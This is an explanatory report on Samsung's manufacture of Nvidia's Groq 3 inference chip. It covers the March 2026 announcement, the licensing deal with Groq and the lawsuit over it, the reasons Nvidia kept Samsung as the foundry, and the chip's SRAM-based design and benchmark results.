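# Samsung's manufacture of Nvidia's Groq 3 inference chip

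## What Nvidia announced in March 2026

The Groq 3, whose part name is LP30, is a processor for running AI models at high speed. Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells it, and Samsung Electronics of South Korea manufactures it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed this on 16 March 2026 in his keynote at GTC, the company's developer conference in San Jose, California. He thanked Samsung, "who manufactures the Groq LP 30 chip for us", and added that "they're cranking as hard as they can". According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the speech, he also said that the chip was in production and that "we'll ship it in the second half, probably about Q3 timeframe".

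Huang thanked Samsung in a few sentences of a speech that lasted two hours and nineteen minutes. People have since argued that the order makes Nvidia less dependent on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of its main AI processors, and restores Samsung as a maker of AI processors. Both arguments depend heavily on how many chips Samsung will make and for how long, and Huang didn't say either.

### Designers, foundries and inference

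Nvidia is a "fabless" company (Henry Fund, 2025), meaning that it designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to partners. These partners are foundries, businesses that make chips for other companies in large plants called fabs (LaPedus, *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*). TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) works only as a foundry, while Samsung also makes phones, televisions and memory chips. Customers of Samsung's foundry division include Tesla, Apple and Samsung's own phone business.

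Samsung runs the world's second-largest foundry business, with about a twelfth of TSMC's revenue. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at nearly $40.2 billion, or 72.5% of the market, and Samsung's foundry revenue at $3.26 billion, or 5.9%. A single order that would barely change TSMC's revenue could therefore matter a good deal to Samsung.

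A foundry sells time on a process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (8nm, 4nm, 2nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, but the number is not the measured size of anything on the chip. Each foundry has its own version of a node, so TSMC could not make a chip laid out for Samsung's 4nm process unless the designer reworked the layout.

Foundries make many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, which they then cut up. Yield is the share of those chips that work. It largely determines the cost of each working chip, because a wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work. Suppose a wafer holds 80 chips (an invented number). At a yield of 80%, it gives 64 working chips, so Nvidia's LPX rack, a cabinet of 256 Groq 3 chips, needs four wafers, compared with eight at a yield of 40%.

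Hwang Sang-jun, the Samsung vice-president in charge of memory development, told reporters at GTC that the Groq 3 was large and would significantly raise demand for wafers (*Groq3 chip in production, shipping in Q3*, Asia Business Daily, 2026). Larger chips require more wafers because fewer fit on each one. A defect also spoils more silicon when it lands on a large chip.

Training is building an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using a lot of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Nvidia's main products, its GPUs (graphics processing units), can do both, but the Groq 3 does only inference (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

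The design came from Groq, a start-up that former Google engineers founded in 2016. Its leader, Jonathan Ross, had invented Google's AI processor, the TPU. Groq calls its chips language processing units, or LPUs. Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license the technology and hire most of the key engineers, according to SamMobile (2026). CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) also describes the licence as non-exclusive.

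### What Huang said and what Samsung added

News reports from the conference mixed together statements by several people. Huang himself, in thanking Samsung, named it as the manufacturer, said the chip was in production and gave a rough shipping date. He did not say how many chips Nvidia had ordered, what it was paying, which plant was making them, which process node the plant was using or how long the contract would last.

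Two other numbers in the keynote could easily be mistaken for the size of an order. Shortly after thanking Samsung, Huang said that Nvidia's supply chain could now build "thousands a week of these systems", but he was talking about racks of Vera Rubin, the company's new GPU platform. Earlier he had suggested that a customer with a lot of coding work might add Groq chips to "maybe 25%" of a data centre. That advice might reflect the demand Nvidia hopes for, but it does not commit anyone to buying chips.

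It is unclear how far production had progressed, because Nvidia and Samsung described it differently. About twenty minutes before thanking Samsung, Huang showed the audience a unit holding eight of the chips and said "we're in volume production now". In a press release the same day, NVIDIA (2026) listed the Groq 3 among seven new chips "in full production", without naming Samsung. But Samsung told reporters at the event that the chip was in the "sampling phase", The Asia Business Daily reported. Sampling normally means supplying early units for a customer to test before large shipments begin.

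These statements may not directly contradict each other, because "in production" has no agreed threshold. A company can use the phrase once a factory is running wafers for a customer, even if the first chips are going into test systems. The English version of the Korean article is also an AI-assisted translation, so "sampling" may be imprecise. Still, Samsung was running the line, and its wording is more specific. The third-quarter shipping date also fits Samsung's wording better, although shipping depends on the racks that house the chips as well. NVIDIA (2026) declared the LPX rack to be in full production on 24 August, five months after it used the same phrase for the chip. On balance, "volume production" looks like a generous description of an early stage in March.

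The sources also differ slightly on the shipping date. Financial News' *Amazing Samsung HBM4!", "Groq is super fast* (2026), from a Korean business daily, quoted Huang as expecting shipments "around the third or fourth quarter". In Nvidia's transcript, he mentions only the third quarter. In its press release, Nvidia promised LPX racks in the second half of the year, with the usual legal warning that release dates could change.

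Samsung provided most of the other details. It told reporters that it was making the chip at Pyeongtaek, its large manufacturing site in South Korea, that it had secured initial orders and that it expected demand to rise significantly from 2027. It gave no quantities. Hwang said Samsung would "work hard to supply accordingly" if Nvidia aggressively expanded demand, which suggests that Samsung was still hoping for a bigger order.

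Samsung was also the source for the process node. Jin's Reuters report, *Samsung shares rise after Nvidia's Huang flags tie-up on new AI chips* (2026), attributed the 4nm process to Samsung's display at the conference, not to Huang's speech. After the keynote, Huang visited the display and signed two wafers. He wrote "Groq Super FAST" on a 4nm wafer of Groq chips and "AMAZING HBM4" on a wafer of memory chips. DigitalToday (2026) took these details from a Samsung statement of 17 March. Huang then posed for a photograph with Hwang and with Han Jin-man, the head of the foundry business. The signed Groq wafer is decent evidence that Samsung makes the chip on that node, but not evidence of yield or volume.

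Samsung (2026) did not mention the Groq chip in the press release introducing its GTC exhibits. The main exhibit was HBM4, the latest version of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside a processor in the same package. Samsung most likely left out the Groq chip because Nvidia had not yet announced it. The omission also fits Samsung's emphasis at the show, where it presented itself mainly as a supplier of memory and storage for Vera Rubin.

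The announcement was less new than the headlines suggested. TrendForce's *Key GTC Takeaways* (2026), citing the Korea JoongAng Daily, described Huang's remark as the first confirmation after months of speculation, and as the continuation of an agreement Groq had made before Nvidia's involvement. An earlier TrendForce item about Nvidia's deal with Groq had already relayed a report that Groq signed with Samsung in August 2023 and that Samsung was making Groq's chips on a 4nm process. Huang added a date and Nvidia's public confirmation that the work at Samsung was going ahead.

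### The share price on 17 March

Samsung's shares rose as much as 5% in Seoul on 17 March, to 198,000 won. They were up 3.9% at 196,000 won when Jin first reported the move, about an hour and a half into trading. They closed at 193,900 won, up 5,200 won or 2.76%, according to the Korean reporter Sangyeop Oh.

The wider market was rising too. Business Recorder's *South Korea shares extend rally as chips rise on Nvidia optimism* (2026) shows the KOSPI, the main Korean share index, up 2.73% in mid-morning. The day went as follows, with times in GMT (Seoul is nine hours ahead):

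| Time | Samsung shares | Change | Wider market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:27 | 196,000 won | +3.9% | +2.4% | Jin |
| 02:52 | 196,800 won | +4.3% | +2.7% | Jin |
| Close | 193,900 won | +2.76% | +1.63% | Oh |

Samsung therefore beat the index by about one and a half percentage points in the morning and by 1.1 points at the close. Those gaps slightly understate its lead over other companies, because Samsung has one of the largest weights in the KOSPI and its own rise lifted the index. Even so, much of the 5% gain in the headlines was part of a broader rise in Korean shares. Hyundai Motor and Kia, which don't make AI processors, each gained more than 3% that day.

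The Korea Times' *Seoul shares close higher on oil price retreat, tech boost* (2026) attributes the broader market's rise to lower oil prices, overnight gains on Wall Street and optimism about AI shares. Oil prices had fallen on hopes that the Strait of Hormuz, a route for Middle Eastern oil exports, might reopen. Huang's forecast of $1 trillion in sales had improved sentiment toward AI shares.

The remaining point or so was specific to Samsung, but the company had more than one piece of news. At the same conference it showed HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, for the first time. Samsung gave its speed as 16 gigabits per second on each connection, against 11.7 for HBM4. Investors who bought the shares that morning could have been responding to the memory, the foundry order or Huang's praise for both.

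Samsung makes the base die of HBM4, the bottom chip of the stack, on the same 4nm process as the Groq 3. The company told reporters that growing demand for AI would therefore bring more work to its 4nm lines from both products.

SK hynix, a rival supplier of high-bandwidth memory, is a rough comparison. Its shares were up 2.57% in mid-morning but ended the day down 0.41%. General enthusiasm for memory makers would probably have lifted both stocks, so investors seem to have been responding to something specific to Samsung, though that could have been HBM4E rather than its manufacture of the Groq 3.

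By then, Samsung's share price may also have reflected hopes of a second large AI customer. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, was due to meet Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee, the next day, and Jin mentioned speculation that they would discuss both memory chips and logic chips, the processors that a foundry makes.

The Groq order is still relevant to Samsung's shares. Analysts told Reuters that the news had raised expectations that the foundry division, which had lost billions of dollars a year, could turn around as early as 2027. Sohn In-joon of Heungkuk Securities expected the division to break even later that year, but warned that expensive memory was weakening demand for phones and therefore for the phone chips the foundry makes.

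## How Groq's Samsung contract came to Nvidia

Groq already had a chip in use, its first LPU, before it went to Samsung. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made it on a 14nm process, which was several generations old by 2023. Each chip held 230 megabytes of SRAM, fast memory built into the processor, so even a medium-sized AI model had to run across a large number of them, according to 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article. A newer process would let Groq fit more memory and computing on each chip. GlobalFoundries couldn't offer one because it had dropped its 7nm programme in 2018, so Groq needed another foundry.

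### The agreement of August 2023

On 15 August 2023 Groq (2023) announced that it had contracted with Samsung's foundry business to make its next chip on SF4X, a version of Samsung's 4nm process. Groq planned to keep the architecture of the first chip while improving its speed, power consumption and memory capacity. It also promised faster links between chips, which would allow systems of 85,000 to more than 600,000 of them.

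Samsung's job included helping to design the chip as well as manufacturing it. Groq said it would design the chip with Samsung's Foundry Design Service team, which helps customers turn designs into something the factory can make. That help seems to have been substantial. The Asia Business Daily reported in March 2026 that Samsung's team had helped implement the architecture because Groq, as a start-up, had few designers. Han Jin-man, Samsung's foundry head, told reporters the same month that its engineers had "directly assisted with the design", according to Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* (2026).

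Groq gave two main reasons for picking Samsung. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, praised Samsung's advanced manufacturing technology. The company also called Samsung a "US-based foundry services provider". Samsung has its headquarters in South Korea, so the description must refer to its American plants, an older one in Austin, Texas, and a new one then under construction in nearby Taylor. Groq's engineering and manufacturing were entirely in North America at the time, and it presented the Samsung contract as strengthening that arrangement.

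### From Taylor to Pyeongtaek

Korean newspapers reported the contract as an order for the Taylor plant. KED Global's *Samsung's new US chip fab wins first foundry order from Groq* (2023) reported that production of Groq's chips would start as soon as the plant opened, in the second half of 2024. That would have been about a year before TSMC's delayed first plant in Arizona. The Korea Daily's *Samsung's Taylor plant to make Groq's AI chips on 4nm nodes* noted that nobody had publicly named a customer for Taylor before. Samsung was spending $17 billion on the plant, so even a small start-up was welcome as the first named customer.

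Samsung had encouraged these expectations. Kyung Kye-hyun, who then ran its chip division, wrote on Instagram in July 2023 that Taylor would be mass-producing 4nm chips by the end of 2024. In *Samsung's new foundry plant in Texas*, Baek quoted that post and reported that Groq had agreed to have its chip made at Taylor.

Groq's own press release mentioned that Samsung was building a plant in Taylor but did not commit to making the chip there. Groq or Samsung may have told reporters more than the release contained, or the reporters may have inferred the location from it. The companies have not published the contract, so it is unclear whether Taylor was a firm commitment or just the expected location.

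Samsung makes the Groq 3 at Pyeongtaek, as it told reporters at GTC. It is unclear when or why the work moved there. The most likely reason is delay at Taylor, where Samsung did not start production in 2024 as planned, while it already had 4nm lines running in South Korea.

The change removed American manufacturing, which Groq had advertised as an advantage, but it probably didn't require much redesign. A foundry tries to keep each process the same across its plants, so a chip laid out for Samsung's 4nm process in Texas should also work on that process in Pyeongtaek after some testing, whereas moving a chip to a different foundry is much harder.

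### What Nvidia bought in December 2025

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could in principle license the same technology to others. Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia along with other staff. Groq continued as an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept running GroqCloud, which lets customers use its chips over the internet.

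Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that the company bought no shares in Groq, no existing products and no customer contracts, so the news reports that often call the deal an acquisition are inaccurate. According to the report, Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion. The other $3 billion of the $20 billion reported in headlines appears to be Nvidia stock for the employees who moved, a figure that emerged in a lawsuit ten months later.

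In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology Groq had already developed at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, as goodwill, which is the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any specific asset. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology.

Companies normally record goodwill when they buy a business, so the accounts give some support to critics who see the deal as a takeover. Two US senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), wrote to Huang in March that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They argued that the licence would be worth much less to any other company, because the people who could improve the technology now worked for Nvidia. They also suspected that Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid the antitrust review that US authorities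 carry out before large mergers, and asked Huang whether it had.

The senators are probably right that Nvidia got most of what a buyer of Groq would have wanted. But if Nvidia had bought the whole company, Groq's contract with Samsung would normally have come with it. Since Nvidia bought only a licence, either Groq must have transferred the contract or Nvidia must have signed a new one with Samsung. Nvidia did not mention Samsung in its note on the deal, and neither company has said which of these happened. Saying that Nvidia inherited the contract is therefore a simplification. Nvidia did gain the use of a design that Groq and Samsung had prepared for Samsung's factories, along with many of the engineers who had worked on it.

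### The lawsuit by former Groq engineers

More of the terms became public in October 2026, when two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. Both had left Groq before the deal but still held shares, according to *Groq遭起诉* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界 that drew on reports by CNBC and the Financial Times.

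The defendants are Groq's directors and a former officer, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. The Korean reporter 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실*, described the suit as against Nvidia and others. Law360's description is more likely to be correct because it is more specific and comes from a legal news service.

According to the engineers' complaint, Nvidia paid about $17 billion of the $20 billion as a licence fee, which all of Groq's shareholders shared. The complaint says the other $3 billion or so was restricted Nvidia stock for the executives and employees who moved to Nvidia. Staff usually receive such stock in stages, and only if they stay. The $17 billion matches Nvidia's own accounts, which makes this part of the complaint fairly reliable. Only the complaint gives the $3 billion figure, though it would explain the gap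 between Nvidia's figure and the reported total.

The engineers mainly object that Groq's board handed over the company's technology and staff without a shareholder vote and without trying to get the best price. They say this cost ordinary shareholders billions of dollars and left them owning little more than a shell. They also object to the tax treatment. Because the deal was a licence rather than a sale of the company, the $17 billion counted as taxable income for Groq, which reduced the amount left for shareholders. Nvidia reported that it could deduct its goodwill for tax purposes.

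Groq called the suit baseless and said it would fight it. It said the agreement had provided considerable value to the company, its investors and its employees. 권 also reported that 150 to 200 engineers had moved to Nvidia, and that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the deal had bypassed merger review and restricted competition.

The court has not ruled on whether the board acted properly, and its decision wouldn't change where Samsung makes the chip. But the suit helps show how little of Groq's chip business remained at Groq. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reported that Groq now plans to install Nvidia's LPX racks. Groq, which originally hired Samsung, would then get Samsung-made chips through Nvidia.

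### Did Nvidia choose Samsung?

When reporters at GTC asked Han why Nvidia had chosen Samsung, he said that Samsung and Groq had been working together since 2023. When Nvidia became involved, he said, "we wondered whether they might use another foundry". He believed Nvidia must have evaluated the chip's performance and seen enough potential to continue. He added that Samsung's 4nm process was "by no means inferior".

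Han, the head of Samsung's foundry business, has an obvious interest in presenting the order as a vote of confidence, and he was guessing at Nvidia's reasoning. But Nvidia was apparently free to leave Samsung, because Han would have had no reason to wonder about its choice if the 2023 contract had obliged it to stay.

Moving the Groq 3 from Samsung to TSMC would have been slow and expensive. Engineers can describe what a chip does without much reference to a particular foundry, but they build its physical layout from small standard circuits that the foundry supplies for its own process. They place these circuits, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. The memory blocks and the high-speed connections to other chips also have to suit the process. Nvidia would have had to repeat all of this with TSMC's circuits and rules, pay for new masks (the stencils that print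 the pattern on a wafer) and test the result. It would also have had to replace the work of Samsung's design team.

Groq's history gives a rough idea of how long it takes to move a chip design between foundries. In 2023 Groq set out to move an existing architecture from GlobalFoundries to Samsung, and Nvidia announced production of the Groq 3 in March 2026, 31 months later. That overstates the time needed for the move alone, because Groq was also jumping several process generations and improving the chip, with far fewer engineers than Nvidia. Even so, switching to TSMC would almost certainly have delayed the chip past 2026.

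The timing of Nvidia's announcement also suggests that the design was complete before the licence deal. On 16 March, less than twelve weeks after the deal, Huang said the chip was in production. Wafers on a process this advanced typically spend around three months in the factory. Samsung therefore probably started making early versions before Nvidia signed, and Nvidia had no time to choose a foundry and prepare a new layout.

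Nvidia made the Groq 3 part of its Vera Rubin platform, though it didn't have to sell the chip. It could have used the licence and the engineers to develop a later product and let the Samsung version lapse. Its accounts suggest that this would have been reasonable, since it attributed so much of the price to the workforce and future development.

Nvidia's apparent decision to drop another chip, the Rubin CPX, supports the idea that this was a serious commitment. Nvidia had announced the CPX in September 2025 as an inference processor for the same platform, but it was missing from Huang's slides at GTC in March. 3DTested concluded that Nvidia had probably dropped it in favour of the Groq 3, but noted that Nvidia had not confirmed this.

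But the CPX was meant to speed up the phase in which a model reads the user's input, whereas the Groq 3 speeds up decode, the phase in which it writes the answer. The CPX also depended on GDDR7, a type of graphics memory whose production was still growing, while the Groq 3 doesn't need large amounts of separate memory. If Nvidia did drop the CPX, these differences are enough to explain why, and neither involves Samsung's manufacturing. So although the change is good evidence that Nvidia wanted the Groq 3, it is only weak evidence that Nvidia wanted Samsung as a manufacturer.

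The reports of a larger order are also unclear. 3DTested wrote that Samsung had raised production from roughly 9,000 wafers to about 15,000, but did not name a source or say what period the figures covered. It linked the increase to the change from samples to commercial manufacturing, which may have been planned from the start. Han's comments are better evidence. He said Samsung had received more orders for the year than it first expected, although he gave no numbers.

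Some increase is plausible because Nvidia can sell far more chips than Groq could. Groq was aiming for $500 million in revenue in 2025. Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending in January 2026 was $215.9 billion, more than 400 times as much. Groq alone could hardly have placed an order large enough to matter to Samsung's foundry business.

It is therefore accurate to say that Nvidia chose the chip and the number of wafers, but misleading to say that it chose the foundry. Groq picked Samsung in 2023, when Nvidia had no part in the decision. Nvidia later judged that Samsung's version was good enough to sell, when the alternative was a long delay. That does not show that Nvidia would prefer Samsung to TSMC if both options were open. Its choice of foundry for the chip's successors will be better evidence of its preference.

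## How the Groq 3 chip works and why Samsung could make it

By 2026 the leading AI processors were moving to 3nm-class processes, according to *Nvidia*, an analysis of the GTC announcements by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026). Samsung's 4nm process was therefore about a generation behind when Nvidia adopted the Groq 3. That mattered less than it would have for a GPU, because the Groq 3 gets most of its speed from on-chip memory and careful scheduling, and relatively little from packing in more computing circuits.

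### Why memory speed limits decode

Before decode, the model processes the user's prompt in a stage called prefill. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the processor can work on thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In decode, the model has to generate tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token it produces, the processor has to read again from memory every weight the model uses for that token. It does little arithmetic by comparison, only one multiplication and one addition per weight. When a processor serves only a few users, the time to produce each token therefore depends on how fast it can read the weights and the conversation so far, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains.

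GPU operators usually reduce this problem by serving many users together. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so it needs fewer reads per token. But each step then takes longer, and a step normally gives each user only one token. Operators therefore have to trade total output against the speed each user gets, two goals that Huang calls "enemies of each other" in NVIDIA's transcript of the keynote.

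Nvidia intends speeds of thousands of tokens a second mainly for AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a long task such as writing software. Nvidia calculates that an agent generating 5,000 tokens in one step waits 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second, and about 1.5 seconds at the speed of the LPX rack. Over hundreds of steps, the difference could be hours. Someone reading a chatbot's reply gains little from the extra speed.

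### SRAM instead of HBM

Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM4 and can read it at 22 terabytes a second, while a Groq 3 has 500 MB of SRAM and can read it at 150 terabytes a second (3DTested). The GPU has 576 times as much memory, but the Groq 3 reads its memory nearly seven times as fast. SRAM is fast partly because the chip can read many blocks of it at once. The chip has so little SRAM because each bit takes up a lot of silicon.

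Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, makes a convenient example. At one byte per weight it takes up 31 GB, so it needs about 62 Groq 3 chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out in a report from the chip conference where Nvidia presented the rack in August. The rest follows by division:

| | One Rubin GPU | 62 Groq 3 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 31 GB |
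| Combined reading speed | 22 TB/s | 9,300 TB/s |
| Time to read all the weights once | 1.4 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds |
| Most tokens per second at that speed | about 710 | about 300,000 |

The last row assumes that each pass over the weights produces one token and that nothing else takes time, so no real system will reach those figures. The comparison also favors the Groq 3 because it sets 62 chips against one GPU. If 62 Rubin GPUs shared the weights, they could read them in about 23 microseconds. But one GPU can hold this model, while running it on Groq 3 chips takes dozens of them.

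The number of chips becomes a serious problem with bigger models. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 2,000 chips, or eight LPX racks. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. That reduces how much the chips have to read, but not how much they have to store, because the next token may need any of the experts.

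A full LPX rack holds 128 GB of SRAM, less than half the memory of a single Rubin GPU. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) asks whether Nvidia intended the racks for trillion-parameter models, and suggests that models of around 70 billion parameters might be enough for writing code. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) says that processors relying on SRAM alone, such as those from Groq and its competitor Cerebras, were a plausible idea a decade ago, but that language models soon outgrew them.

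Huang largely accepted this criticism. He told the GTC audience that the shortage of memory had kept Groq out of the mainstream, and his solution was to use many chips and put GPUs next to them. Nvidia also lists 12 terabytes of DDR5, the slower memory that servers ordinarily use, in each rack. The rack Nvidia showed in March held 256 chips in 32 trays of eight. The production version has the same total but puts sixteen chips in each tray, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

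### A schedule fixed in advance

Most processors make many decisions while a program is running. They keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories, and have to wait when the data they need isn't there. If two processors need the same link at the same time, the hardware decides which goes first. These decisions make processors flexible, but also make it hard to predict exactly how long a job will take.

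The Groq 3 has no caches and therefore, as StorageReview notes, no cache misses. The compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chips, plans everything before the model runs: where each weight sits, when each chip multiplies, and on which clock cycle a result travels over which link. NVIDIA explains that the hardware corrects the slight drift between the chips' clocks to keep hundreds of chips synchronized.

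This is especially useful when dozens of chips share the work on a single token. They have to exchange many small pieces of data, and on an ordinary network the setup time for each transfer can cancel out the time saved by sharing. A conventional transfer may start with a request and a confirmation, then wait for a free link. In an LPX rack, the sending chip transmits on the planned cycle and the receiving chip uses the data on the cycle it arrives. The chips also work in small units of 320 bytes, so a chip can send the beginning of a result while still calculating the rest.

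Each Groq 3 has 96 links to other chips, and each link carries 112 gigabits a second. A chip can pass on data meant for another chip, so the rack doesn't need a separate switch between them.

A fixed schedule works badly when anything is unpredictable. GPUs don't run on the Groq chips' schedule, so Nvidia has put a reconfigurable chip called an FPGA between the two, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). Mixtures of experts are also hard to schedule, because the choice of experts depends on the text and the compiler can't predict it.

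### How GPUs and LPUs share the work

A language model is a stack of layers, and most layers have two main steps. In the attention step, the model relates the current token to the earlier ones. In the feed-forward step, it processes each token separately using a large set of fixed weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are part of the feed-forward step.

Attention relies on the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which saves the model from processing the whole conversation again. For large models, Nvidia's main plan is to divide each layer between the two kinds of chip:

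1. Rubin GPUs process the prompt and build the KV cache in their HBM.
2. To produce a new token, the GPUs carry out the attention step of the first layer, reading the KV cache as they go.
3. They send the intermediate result to the LPX racks over Ethernet.
4. The Groq 3 chips carry out the feed-forward step with the weights in their SRAM, and send the result back.
5. The GPUs and LPUs go through steps 2 to 4 for each remaining layer. The model then produces its token, and the loop starts again for the next one.

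This division suits both chips. The KV cache is different for every user and grows with the conversation, so it needs the GPUs' large memory. The feed-forward weights are the same for everyone and stay in place, so they work well with a fixed schedule. Patel and colleagues add that moving the feed-forward work off the GPUs frees HBM for more KV cache, so the same GPUs can serve more users.

The main drawback is delay, because data must cross the network and back in every layer where the chips divide the work. Huang said a special Ethernet mode cuts this delay by about half. Nvidia also divides requests into small groups, so the LPUs can work on one group while the GPUs work on another. This keeps the hardware busy, but it can't remove the delay for an individual user, whose token still has to make every trip.

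NVIDIA describes two other arrangements. In the first, the GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache to the LPUs, which do all of decode. In the second, called speculative decoding, the LPUs run a small draft model that predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model on the GPUs checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are good, each pass can produce several tokens.

### What the speed tests measured

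The best evidence of the chip's speed comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services. It measured the LPX rack on 21 August 2026 at 3,431 tokens a second. The next-fastest public service for the same model managed 870. Nvidia has published other figures, and the conditions differ a good deal:

| Result | Source of the figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3,431 tokens a second | Artificial Analysis | Gemma 4 31B; 100,000-token context; private endpoint; one request at a time; median of 50 |
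| 4,767 tokens a second | NVIDIA | Gemma 4 31B; coding questions from a test called SPEED-Bench; median |
| 10,996 tokens a second | NVIDIA | Gemma 4 31B; demonstration at the August conference |
| Up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt | NVIDIA | Projection for a model with 2 trillion parameters; 400,000-token context; 400 tokens a second per user; Rubin GPUs with LPX against the older GB200 NVL72 |

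The LPX rack's endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests, was private and not yet on sale. The rack therefore handled only the test's requests, while the competing services were also handling other customers' requests on shared servers. Tom's Hardware warns that the results are not directly comparable for this reason. The 3,431 figure is good evidence of what the rack can do for one user, but the fourfold lead probably overstates its advantage over the competing services.

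Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* says the company sends the same prompts to every endpoint in a run. If it did so here, the main difference was how busy the servers were. ServeTheHome thought the unnamed competitor was probably Cerebras, which makes a single processor from an entire wafer and also relies on SRAM, so the closest rival in this test may have been another SRAM design rather than a GPU.

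At 3,431 tokens a second, each token takes about 290 microseconds. The 62 chips would need only 3.3 microseconds to read the weights, and the arithmetic on those weights should take about one microsecond at the chips' rated speed, so neither explains most of the time.

Most of the remaining time probably goes on coordination between chips. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode, counts the delay in synchronising chips as a basic constraint, along with memory speed, memory capacity and computing power. A message between two Groq 3 chips takes about 350 nanoseconds, according to Tom's Hardware. If a model had 60 layers and each needed four such messages in sequence (both invented numbers), the messages alone would take 84 microseconds. The chips also have to combine their partial results before starting the next step.

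A second test supports this explanation. Artificial Analysis ran the model with a context of 10,000 tokens and measured 3,382 tokens a second, almost the same speed as in the first test. If reading memory had taken most of the time, a context ten times as long should have slowed the rack noticeably.

The system may also have used speculative decoding, in which case each pass took longer than 290 microseconds and produced more than one token on average. Nvidia doesn't mention using it in its post on the test, but the rack exceeded 5,500 tokens a second on a fifth of the SPEED-Bench questions, well above its median. A chip on a fixed schedule should take about the same time for each pass whatever the text is about, so this variation suggests that the system was guessing tokens ahead, more accurately on some questions than on others.

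The figure of 10,996 is less useful. Igor Arsovski, the Nvidia vice-president who presented it, called it "self-reported", and ServeTheHome's account of the talk doesn't give the context length or the number of users.

None of these tests shows how well the GPUs and LPUs work together on a very large model. Gemma 4 31B fits in a single LPX rack, which apparently handled all of decode without GPUs. Nvidia's claim of 35 times more throughput is for the combined system, but Nvidia labels it as projected performance.

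Much of that 35-fold gain also comes from replacing older GPUs with newer ones. Huang said in his keynote that Vera Rubin alone was a tenfold improvement on the previous generation in the most valuable tier of service, and that adding Groq chips raised this to 35-fold. If both numbers refer to the same tier and the same starting point, the Groq chips account for a factor of about 3.5. ServeTheHome reported a similar figure from the August talk, where Nvidia showed up to a fivefold improvement at the highest speeds. Nvidia's charts also showed total output per watt falling as more of the work moved to the LPUs. The LPX rack is therefore useful for selling very fast answers at a high price, while GPUs remain cheaper for producing tokens in bulk.

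### Why Samsung's 4nm process was good enough

HBM has to share a package with the processor, because each stack has far too many connections for an ordinary circuit board. Manufacturers usually mount both on a base with extremely fine wiring, which is a form of advanced packaging. TSMC's version for AI chips is called CoWoS. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that HBM can connect to the processor only through advanced packaging, and that a shortage of it has repeatedly held back AI processor production.

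The Groq 3 doesn't need advanced packaging, because it is a single piece of silicon without HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia can therefore make more of the chips without using up its share of HBM or of TSMC's output. They also say that Samsung's 4nm lines were not as short of capacity as TSMC's 3nm lines. Samsung mostly had to make one good chip, without matching TSMC's CoWoS packaging or fitting its work into TSMC's packaging schedule. The Rubin GPUs that work beside the LPX racks still need both HBM and advanced packaging.

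Because the chip uses so much SRAM, it also loses less by being made on an older process. Computing circuits still shrink with each new generation, but SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. *The Memory Wars*, a newsletter article from BEP Research, puts the area of an SRAM cell at about 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's 5nm process, barely less at 3nm and about 0.0175 at 2nm, a reduction of only 17% from 5nm to 2nm. These figures are for TSMC, but Samsung's 4nm process belongs to roughly the same generation as TSMC's 5nm, so Groq would probably have gained little extra memory by choosing a 3nm process.

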